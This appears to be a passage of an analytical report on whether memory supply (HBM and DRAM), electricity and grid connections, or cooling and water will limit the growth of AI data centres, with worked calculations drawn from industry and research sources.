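The vertical channels also take up space. Patel, Xie and Bennett report that in one generation of SK Hynix's process, ordinary memory holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and HBM holds 0.16, so HBM needs 1.85 times the area per bit. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one with everything included. Lower yields presumably explain much of the difference. By June, Micron said the ratio was above three to one and rising, according to S&P Global (2026). Each bit of HBM produced therefore means about three fewer bits of ordinary memory.

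SK Hynix had 58% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026). A newcomer has to master modern DRAM first, then work out a layout of channels that carries enough power to the top of the memory stack without overheating it. Each maker keeps its layout secret. Even Samsung has struggled with yields. In 2025, the Chinese maker CXMT was preparing to mass-produce HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016.

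Some of the equipment for making HBM comes from very few suppliers. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from one company, Hanmi. When it ordered some from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues reckon the withdrawal could have stopped HBM shipments within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix placed another order with Hanmi, and the teams came back.

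### The memory in a one-gigawatt site

The Rubin site in the previous section has about 250,000 accelerators. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks for each. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) lists 288 GB of memory for a high-end accelerator, which would be 36 GB per stack.

250,000 × 8 = 2 million stacks

250,000 × 288 GB = 72 million GB = 576 million gigabits

The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the site's HBM would cost $1.7 billion to $3.2 billion. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the world HBM market would grow about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028. That implies a market of about $69 billion in 2027, and the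 site would take 2.5 to 4.6% of it. The true share is probably lower, because HBM prices have risen sharply since the forecast and Micron likely assumed a lower price per gigabit.

HBM accounts for less than half of Dylan Patel's figure of 170,000 memory wafers. Two million twelve-layer stacks contain 24 million dies. At the density given above, each die covers 150 square millimetres, so the stacks would need about 51,000 wafers if every die worked and 77,000 if a third failed. The remaining wafers would have to supply the site's servers with ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

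### Prices and new factories

The price of a common type of PC memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the software engineer Martin Alderson. DRAM contract prices then rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to TrendForce figures in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). That article forecasts a further 20% rise in the fourth quarter, while Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts 10 to 15%. Contract prices would then have nearly tripled in three quarters.

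TrendForce expects smaller price rises in 2027, totalling 8 to 31% over the year. Smaller rises do not prove that the shortage is easing, because long-term contracts cap the price of almost half the memory that buyers now order (Megaobzor, *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, 2026).

In August 2026 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, and the company repeated this in October. Micron says it can't yet see when supply will match demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026). As with TSMC, the contracts customers have signed are stronger evidence. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). On Micron's September earnings call, executives said customers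 had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. Customers have also pledged $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, under contracts that require them to pay even if they don't take the memory.

Micron expects the industry's DRAM output, measured in bits, to grow by slightly more than 20% a year. Manufacturers used to get much of their growth from denser chips, but density now improves more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a DRAM die once quadrupled every three to six years, and that the latest fourfold gain will take more than ten years. Increasing output faster therefore requires more clean rooms.

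| Company | Site | What it adds | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Idaho, first fab | DRAM wafers | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Singapore | HBM packaging | 2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, fifth line | Memory wafers | 2028 |
| Micron | Idaho, second fab | DRAM wafers | End of 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Indiana | HBM packaging | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Micron | New York | DRAM wafers | 2030 or later |

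Micron's dates come from its December 2025 remarks, and Samsung's from its November 2025 announcement. The Indiana plant will package wafers made in South Korea, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*, so it adds no DRAM of its own. SK Hynix's board has separately approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031, most of it for fabs in South Korea. Micron is also raising its construction budget, but mainly for clean rooms that won't be ready until late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Few of these projects will add to the memory supply in 2027.

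The memory makers could afford to build more. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it plans to invest at least 40 trillion won over the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from a one-off gain on another investment. But like TSMC, memory makers bear the loss if a new fab stands idle.

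### The 15-gigawatt estimate

In January 2026 Alderson argued that the supply of DRAM would support only 15 gigawatts of new AI infrastructure. He took the figure from a note by the bank Macquarie and spread it over two years, with 7.5 gigawatts in each of 2026 and 2027. By his arithmetic, 7.5 gigawatts would power about 2 million of Nvidia's GB200s, which could generate perhaps 500 million tokens a second. That is 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 43 million people to use a million each. Because demand has peaks and much capacity sits idle between them, Alderson expected even the full 15 gigawatts to serve only about 30 million people using that much.

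The figure can be checked against the supply of HBM. A GB200 combines two accelerators, each with 192 GB:

2 million × 2 × 192 GB = 768 million GB ≈ 6.1 billion gigabits a year

Micron's forecast implies an HBM market of about $49 billion in 2026. At $5.50 per gigabit, the top of TrendForce's range for 2027, that buys 8.9 billion gigabits, enough for 11 gigawatts of GB200s. At $3 per gigabit, it buys enough for 20 gigawatts. The same method gives 22 to 40 gigawatts of Rubin in 2027. Over the two years, HBM would support 33 to 60 gigawatts, two to four times Alderson's cap. Ordinary server memory could still set a lower limit. Alderson does not say how Macquarie arrived at its number.

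Later estimates are also well above 15 gigawatts. Dylan Patel estimates about 20 gigawatts in 2026 for the United States alone. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips needed about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the stock's total compute again grows 2.6-fold, the new chips will need roughly another 30 gigawatts, even allowing for better efficiency.

Macquarie's note assumed the current supply of DRAM, but manufacturers have since raised output and moved wafers from consumer products to AI. Alderson was right that memory would become scarce and expensive, but wrong to treat the supply as a hard cap.

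### Past gluts

Memory makers have built too much in past booms, and if they do so again, the shortage could end well before 2030. Kwak expects milder cycles from now on. He argues that makers now tailor much of what was once a standard product to particular customers, and so know more about future demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. Investors are less confident. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

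Binding contracts make a sudden collapse in orders less likely. If AI spending did fall and a memory glut followed, that would hardly refute the case for a memory limit, because the lack of spending would have stopped growth before a memory shortage could.

### Outbidding phones and PCs

AI companies can also get more memory by outbidding phone and PC makers, and they are already doing so. Smartphone production is shrinking and the supply of PC memory may fall in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026). In Micron's latest quarter, only its consumer division shipped less memory.

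How long AI's demand for memory can keep outgrowing DRAM supply depends on the share of DRAM that AI already takes. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and uses 700 watts, while a Rubin accelerator has 288 GB and uses an assumed 2,000 watts, so memory per watt has risen by about a quarter in four years. The memory that AI needs should therefore grow at least as fast as the power of newly installed chips, which grows about 1.9-fold a year on trend, while DRAM output grows about 1.22-fold. At those rates, AI would need the entire DRAM supply in about three years if it took a quarter of it today, or in about a year and a half if it took half.

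Consumer memory is also very profitable. Micron's operating margin is 88% in its consumer division and 76% in its cloud division. HBM still earns less than ordinary DRAM, though higher prices for 2027 are narrowing the gap.

Higher memory prices leave large cloud companies less to spend on everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will rise from 47% of their capex in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total capex grows by half. On those numbers, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with rapid growth in data centres, so the forecast may be too high.

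### Using less memory

Developers can store weights in fewer bits. In the H100 example, 4-bit weights would take 35 GB instead of 70, which would halve the reading time and leave room for about 34 short conversations instead of seven. Patel and Singh report that some methods compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. The numbers computed while the model runs are harder to store in fewer bits, because a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Developers can also shrink the stored context. DeepSeek's models keep a compressed version that takes about a tenth of the space.

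These savings are large, but each can be made only once. Developers also tend to use them up. Patel and colleagues observe that every increase in HBM has soon led to larger models and longer contexts.

Stacks of flash memory could hold about ten times as much data as HBM at a similar reading speed. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a model's fixed weights but not its context, which grows with every token. Ma and Patterson expect systems that use flash to need some DRAM as well.

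IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering cutting the HBM stacks of its coming Rubin Ultra from twelve layers to eight to save memory. Each accelerator would lose a third of its memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more accelerators. Each gigabit would cost 10 to 20% more, because fewer layers would share the cost of the base die. If the report is true, Nvidia probably expects memory to limit its 2027 shipments more than processors or packaging, since the extra accelerators would need more of both.

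## The case that electricity and sites limit growth first

A finished accelerator still needs a building with electricity. People who expect power to limit AI growth first argue that chips arrive within months of an order, while a grid connection, a substation or a power station takes years. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably limit training runs first and chip manufacturing second.

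The most detailed recent version of this case is *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's own firm. It forecasts that American data centres will add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 in 2030. The grid gains only about 15 gigawatts a year of firm capacity, which operators can count on when supply is tightest, and that yearly gain will rise to slightly more than 20 gigawatts by 2030. Factories and other customers also need part of that new capacity. On this estimate, the country's spare firm capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

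SemiAnalysis sells energy data, so it profits from interest in a power shortage. But figures from PJM, which runs the largest American grid, also show a shortage. Its capacity auction for 2027/28 left a reserve of 14.4%, about 6.5 gigawatts short of the 20% target.

Solar farms and batteries each add more than 20 gigawatts a year, but they raise firm capacity by much less. All the solar farms in a region produce power during roughly the same hours, so once the region has enough for the afternoon, another farm does little for the evening. Four-hour batteries can prevent shortages of up to four hours. Once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk is of longer shortages, which more four-hour batteries do little to reduce.

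### What a one-gigawatt site needs

A developer first needs land, which rarely delays a project. Patel points out that data centres take up little space in a country as large as the United States. The developer then asks the local utility for a connection, and engineers study which lines and substations the new demand would overload. The utility builds the upgrades and installs transformers, which lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the site can use. Somebody also has to generate the extra electricity, either at a power station on the grid or at the site.

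*Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (The Energy Mag, 2026) gives a timetable for the grid study in Texas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes the steps for sites that generate their own power.

| Step | Time needed | Can start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid study | about 15 months in Texas, before the state paused it | when the developer controls the land | The Energy Mag |
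| Grid connection | often until about 2030, or 3 to 4 years | with the study | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Power station transformers and gas turbines | 3 to 4 years each, formerly 18 months | at once, if the buyer takes the risk | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New gas power station on the grid | at least 4 years, up to 6 for the most efficient type | alongside the data centre | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
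| Air permit for on-site generators | a year or more, even in the fastest states | when the plant design is ready | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Building | 8 months to a year | when the developer has the land | Patel |
| Skilled labour | 3 to 12 months on site per contractor | with construction | Patel |

Many of these steps can run in parallel, so the opening date depends on the longest sequence of steps that must be done one after another. Suppose a developer buys land in January 2027 and the site's own transformers take as long as those for power stations. If the developer orders everything on the first day, the building is ready by the end of 2027 and the grid study by April 2028, but the transformers don't arrive until 2030 or early 2031. If the developer waits for the study before ordering the transformers, they arrive between April 2031 and April 2032. In either case, finishing the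 building sooner would not bring the opening forward, because the transformers arrive last.

Ordering early is risky because many projects fail late. Since 2020, developers in PJM's region have abandoned power projects totalling about 24 gigawatts after signing connection agreements. Utilities also miss their dates. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

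These times don't apply everywhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Their developers found places where the grid still had spare capacity, or they installed their own generators.

### Why the Texas queue overstates demand

The most quoted evidence of a power shortage is the interconnection queue of ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. Large users had requested connections for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 the total exceeded 474 gigawatts, and about 90% of the projects were data centres (National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*). The Texas grid's record demand is slightly more than 90 gigawatts.

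Requests for power used to be cheap. Holbrook and colleagues say developers could prepare a credible site for a few million dollars at most and sell it at a quick profit. Large cloud companies also apply in several places for the same data centre. Suppose a company wants one gigawatt and applies for it in three places, while two speculators each request a gigawatt, hoping to sell their sites to that company. The queue grows by five gigawatts, but the company builds only one.

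Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, to discourage such requests. Applicants now have to prove that they control the site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, as Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, explains. In September 2026 ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests for its first joint study:

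| Class | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the first study | 373 | 302.2 |

The three classes add up to almost 497 gigawatts, more than the queue's reported total, so the two counts evidently cover different requests. Only 13% of the sorted demand reached the top tier.

In March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9 gigawatts to draw power but observed only 3.9 gigawatts in operation, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tracker. The load in operation was about 1% of the load requested. Most of the requests arrived after 2024, and many ask for power in later years, so this share is not a success rate.

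The queue is a poor measure of demand, but the 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier still support the argument that power limits growth, because they equal almost three quarters of Texas's record peak demand. The doubtful requests also delay the serious ones, because engineers can't tell which lines a project will overload until they know which nearby projects will be built.

### How much power AI may need by 2030

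Projections that start from chips and buildings avoid the duplicates, but they also disagree. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends current trends and finds that American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. SemiAnalysis expects much more, though its figures cover data centres of every kind. If yearly additions grow at a constant rate from 21 to 84 gigawatts, they total about 236 gigawatts over the five years.

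Even the SemiAnalysis forecast implies slower growth. A fourfold rise in four years is about 1.4-fold a year, well short of the 1.9-fold needed to continue the present trend. Even with more efficient chips, the compute added would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, unless other countries built much faster. Electricity may not be the cause, because the firm also considered chip supply in its forecast.

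For single training runs, Epoch AI worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the power industry. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes that the leading chips become 40% more efficient each year. Longer runs, which need fewer chips at once, have also saved power. But many runs already exceed 100 days, and Epoch AI expects their length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, down from 26 to 50%. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, the power for the largest run would have to triple each year:

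5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 3.1

The power needed for the largest AI training runs has roughly doubled each year. Ostrovsky estimates that a single run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate. Developers could spread such a run over several sites joined by fibre-optic cable.

### Colossus 1 and Hyperion

In 2024 xAI brought Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis, into operation in 122 days. It saved time by moving into an idle appliance factory near a gas line and setting up gas turbines beside the building instead of waiting for all its power to come from the grid.

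Meta's Hyperion is a new site in Louisiana, and the local utility, Entergy, is building gas power stations to supply it through the grid. Epoch AI's timeline for the site starts in December 2024 and projects the first computing capacity, 3.7 million H100e, for January 2028. Ostrovsky puts the first phase at 1.7 gigawatts. The gas pipeline for the power stations is due in February 2028, 19 months after the federal filing in July 2026. That is a month after the site is due to open, so Entergy may have to supply the site from other plants at first.

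Hyperion will have taken nine times as long as Colossus 1, but it is twelve times as large. It will add about 46 megawatts per month over its 37 months, while Colossus 1 added 35 per month. Colossus 1 shows how fast a company can get its first hundred megawatts when a building and fuel are already there, but it is little evidence of how long a new gigawatt takes.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was built at closer to the usual pace. Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity there in June 2025 and estimates about a million H100e for November 2026. According to The Information, the builders had aimed for mid-2026, so they finished several months late. Expanding the campus will be harder. Oracle had talked of up to 20 buildings, but the grid can supply only eight until new transmission lines are ready, which will take several years.

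### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can install generators on their own side of the electricity meter, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for such equipment for AI, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. Most of these orders have yet to become working plants, and only about 3 gigawatts of American IT capacity will run on behind-the-meter power by the end of the year.

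A power plant for one gigawatt of IT power typically costs about $5 billion, and Patel's figures give a similar result. He adds 20 to 30% for cooling and losses, and grid operators keep about 20% spare capacity on top, so a gigawatt of IT power needs roughly 1.5 gigawatts of generators. At $3,500 per kilowatt, the top of his range, those generators cost about $5.3 billion. The most efficient gas plants cost $1,500 per kilowatt but take the longest to build.

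Off-grid sites may need even more generators. Texas has permitted 620 gas engines totaling 2.58 gigawatts for an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The campus is to have 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. The extra capacity presumably covers cooling, losses and engines under repair.

The big turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Some buyers pay extra for an earlier one. In one public case, the premium was 16% over the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. Most new orders now go to makers of piston engines, which power companies rarely want. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its yearly output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 by 2030.

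Gas plants also pollute, and permits limit how much. Suppose a plant emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a low rate that requires exhaust treatment, and supplies one gigawatt all year:

0.1 g × 1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 tonnes, or about 965 US tons

An American plant of this kind needs a full federal review, which can add years, if it emits more than 250 US tons a year. The developers of Project Jupiter, an Oracle site in New Mexico, split their plant in two and asked for a limit of 248.9 tons for one half. The state replied that it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developers switched to fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it and would cut these emissions by about 92%. In August the state's supreme court halted the permit process anyway. The site's gas pipeline was due that month,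 but the builder had not begun to lay it.

In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines. The effect on the climate is still small. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres of all kinds cause less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions. But the new gas plants have raised the non-renewable share of data centres' energy supply from about 60% in 2020 to 65%, compared with 57% for the American grid.

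A site without a grid connection also has to keep its own supply steady. During training, thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and swings like these wear out turbine shafts. On a large grid, the heavy spinning generators of many power stations absorb the swings. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them instead.

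### Using less at peak hours

Data centres could avoid the queue more cheaply by using the grid when it has power to spare. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all at peak times.

For a one-gigawatt site, 0.25% of a year's consumption equals 22 hours at full power. Its hardware and buildings cost about $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year over five years, so leaving them idle for 22 hours would waste about $16 million, far less than the $5 billion cost of a power plant. Meta also runs many of its AI data centres without backup generators and aims for only 99% uptime there, so it already accepts up to 88 hours of outages a year.

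Texas has created two connection types that limit how much power a large site draws from the grid. A site with its own generators can, for example, have 1,000 megawatts of load if it never draws more than 100 megawatts from the grid. A site without generators can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT, the grid operator, reduce its load whenever the lines are overloaded. Batteries can supply some of the missing power, though most run down after a few hours.

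Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that such agreements could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to delay wide use. The 76 gigawatts are also a national total, so they don't help a site whose local line is full at all hours.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Patel, a co-author of *US Grid Constraints*, accepts that the grid is slow, but argues that electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI compute that buyers can afford almost any way of generating it, even an inefficient one. When his interviewer mentioned a turbine part with a waiting list beyond 2030, Patel replied that there were many other ways to make electricity. He said that jet engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries could each supply tens of gigawatts, and that their supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. Epoch AI has also moved towards this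 position. A December 2025 newsletter listed in its *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Electricity therefore makes up about 10 cents of the $1.40, or 7%. With site power of about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the price is about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same price gives the yearly bill for the one-gigawatt site:

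1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.07 ≈ $0.61 billion

The newer Rubin site costs $50 billion by Patel's estimate. He measures it by IT power, so it draws about 1.25 gigawatts in all.

| Yearly cost | Site like New Carlisle | Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and buildings, over five years | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Electricity at 7 cents | $0.61 billion (9% of the total) | $0.77 billion (7%) |
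| Electricity at 14 cents | $1.23 billion (16%) | $1.53 billion (13%) |

Including interest, staff and repairs in these sums would make electricity's share smaller, while spreading the cost of the buildings over more than five years would make it slightly larger. Either way, doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by less than a tenth. An on-site plant written off over five years adds $1 billion a year before fuel, about a tenth of the yearly cost of the Rubin site. If the chips have already arrived, waiting a year for a grid connection wastes $6 billion to $10 billion of hardware, more than the plant costs.

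Holbrook and colleagues go further, claiming that a lab can earn back the cost of the plant in 20 days because a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year. That revenue depends on the whole gigawatt serving paying customers at current prices, but labs use much of their compute for research and training, which brings in no revenue until later.

Patel is right that power is a small share of the cost, which means buyers will pay for it, but they may still not get it in time. So far, 75 gigawatts are on order and 3 are in operation. Whether developers can build these plants as fast as they can buy the equipment will become clear over the next two years.

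Skilled labour may be harder to obtain than generators. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027, and Patel himself calls labour a "humongous constraint". His interviewer recalled that the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site had about 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 84 gigawatts in one year would require 350,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple and factories in Asia to ship finished sections of data centres. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that assembling the mechanical and electrical systems in factories cuts work on site by about 63%, which would reduce the number of workers needed there from 350,000 to about 130,000.

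## Cooling and water as limits on sites

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, because a chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy. A one-gigawatt site must therefore remove about a gigawatt of heat while it runs. Engineers can cool a site of almost any size, but every method uses electricity, and the most efficient ones often use water too. Researchers who consider cooling a limit on AI point to towns that can't supply the water, and to summer days when the cooling equipment takes power away from the chips.

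### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled rack, a cold plate (a metal block with fine channels inside) sits on top of each accelerator. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up the heat and carries it to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of water. The second loop carries the heat outdoors, where a dry cooler blows air over the pipes or a cooling tower lets some water evaporate. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so each stage must be cooler than the one before. When the weather is too hot for that, a chiller (a large refrigerator) has to force the heat out, which takes a lot of electricity.

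The amount of coolant needed follows from one formula:

heat per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4.19 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, expect racks of up to 130 kilowatts in the next generation of AI data centres, nearly 19 times the level of 2021. If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through such a rack, or the air by 15 degrees, the flows are:

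water: 130 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kilograms, or about 3 litres, per second

air: 130 ÷ (1.0 × 15) ≈ 8.7 kilograms, or about 7 cubic metres, per second

A pipe five centimetres wide can carry the water at walking pace, but the air would have to move through the front of the rack at about 6 metres per second. Most data centres use racks of 12 to 20 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis. With the same 15-degree rise, a 15-kilowatt rack needs only about 0.8 cubic metres of air per second.

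The 130-kilowatt rack therefore needs almost nine times as much air as the ordinary one. The power a fan uses rises with the cube of its speed, so pushing nearly nine times the air through the same opening would take about 650 times the fan power. Dense racks switched to liquid cooling for this reason.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that air still carries away at least a fifth of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks. In a 130-kilowatt rack, that is at least 26 kilowatts, more than an ordinary rack produces in total.

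Liquid cooling has plenty of room to improve. If a Rubin package draws 2 kilowatts, its two dies of about 8 square centimetres each give off roughly 125 watts per square centimetre. Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory design that removes 3,000 watts per square centimetre with plain water. Even the 500 to 600 kilowatt racks in some projections would need only about 14 litres of water a second.

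### Evaporation and dry cooling

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. If all the heat of the one-gigawatt site left this way, the daily loss would be:

(10⁹ joules per second × 86,400 seconds) ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram) = 36 million kilograms, or 36 million litres

Operators must also drain some water before its minerals build up in the equipment. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they take in, so the site would need a supply of about 48 million litres a day.

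Evaporation is attractive because it can cool water below the air temperature. At 40 °C and 20% humidity, a perfect cooling tower would cool water to about 23 °C, while a dry cooler could not cool it below 40 °C. Dry coolers use no water, but on hot days their fans must run harder and they may need chillers.

Two ratios describe the trade-off between energy and water in cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy used by the whole site divided by the energy used by the computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water consumed on site, in litres, per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates PUE for American data centers. Han and colleagues collected both ratios for twelve operators, which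 they do not name. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities.

| Data centres | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American data centres, 2024 | 1.45 | not given | Smith and colleagues |
| American AI data centres, 2024 | 1.145 | not given | Smith and colleagues |
| Five hyperscale operators, 2024 | 1.08 to 1.16 | 0.10 to 1.36 | Han and colleagues |
| Seven operators that rent out space, 2024 | 1.23 to 1.46 | 0.06 to 1.28 | Han and colleagues |
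| Simulated liquid cooling with evaporation | 1.07 to 1.18 | 0.38 to 2.63 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Simulated liquid cooling with dry coolers | 1.07 to 1.19 | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |

At a PUE of 1.145, the one-gigawatt site has about 870 megawatts for computing. The five hyperscale operators together consumed 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. At that rate, the site would consume 11 or 12 million litres a day, about a third of the theoretical 36 million.

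Dry cooling can use less electricity than a cooling tower. In the simulations it had the lower PUE in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature, because a cooling tower's spray pumps run all the time while a dry cooler's fans use very little power at low speed. But Han and colleagues report measurements from Nevada in which a site with mostly dry cooling had a yearly PUE 6 to 10% higher than another of the same company's sites, which relies on evaporation.

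### Water on the hottest day

Data centres take a modest share of the water supply over a year. Han and colleagues project that they will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals by American public water systems in 2030. The problem is demand on the hottest days, when a data centre often uses six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times.

Even if a site uses little water over the year, the local utility has to reserve pipes and treatment capacity for the hottest day. Zhang and colleagues found that starting evaporation only when the outside air is above 30 °C, instead of above 1 °C, cuts the median WUE by 98%, to 0.026 litres per kilowatt-hour. The one-gigawatt site would then use about 200 million litres a year, less than it would use in six days of full evaporation.

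Few water utilities have enough spare capacity for a one-gigawatt site, which could use all that a big city's system has left. Based on figures from Han and colleagues, the site would need a peak supply of about 17 to 83 million litres a day, and more in a hot climate. In the latest national survey, from 2006, spare treatment capacity averaged 36 million litres a day in systems serving more than 500,000 people, and 2.7 million across systems of all sizes.

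Han and colleagues describe several places where this has become a problem:

- In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre asked for 23 million litres a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water."
- In Indiana, a data centre may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when its allocation of 30 million litres a day becomes available.
- In Wisconsin, a request for 4.5 million litres a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million.
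- In Virginia, a planned expansion from 8 to 30 million litres a day would require new water sources, which can take 20 years to develop.

The Indiana company describes its cooling as a closed loop. The loop that runs past the chips does recirculate the same water, but the outdoor equipment still evaporates water in very hot weather.

These cases involve shortages, costs and delays, but Han and colleagues report no outright refusals. A developer who can't get enough water can usually install dry coolers instead. Money is a smaller obstacle for the companies than for the towns. If water use per unit of computing stayed at its 2024 level, the new water capacity for American data centres through 2030 would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion. The higher figure is only a quarter of what the hyperscalers spent in the third quarter of 2026.

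### How much computing a hot day costs

Chips and cooling equipment share one grid connection, so a site that cools without water has less power left for computing in summer. In *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026) present simulations of a well-designed liquid-cooled site whose PUE averages below 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. The high values can last 5 to 12 hours a day for several months, too long for most batteries to cover.

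To stay within the grid connection, an operator has to size the computing load for the hottest day, when cooling uses the most power. With a one-gigawatt connection and a PUE of 1.15 on that day, about 870 megawatts remain for computing. In cooler weather, when the PUE falls to 1.05, the site could run about 950 megawatts of computing, so about 80 megawatts go unused for much of the year.

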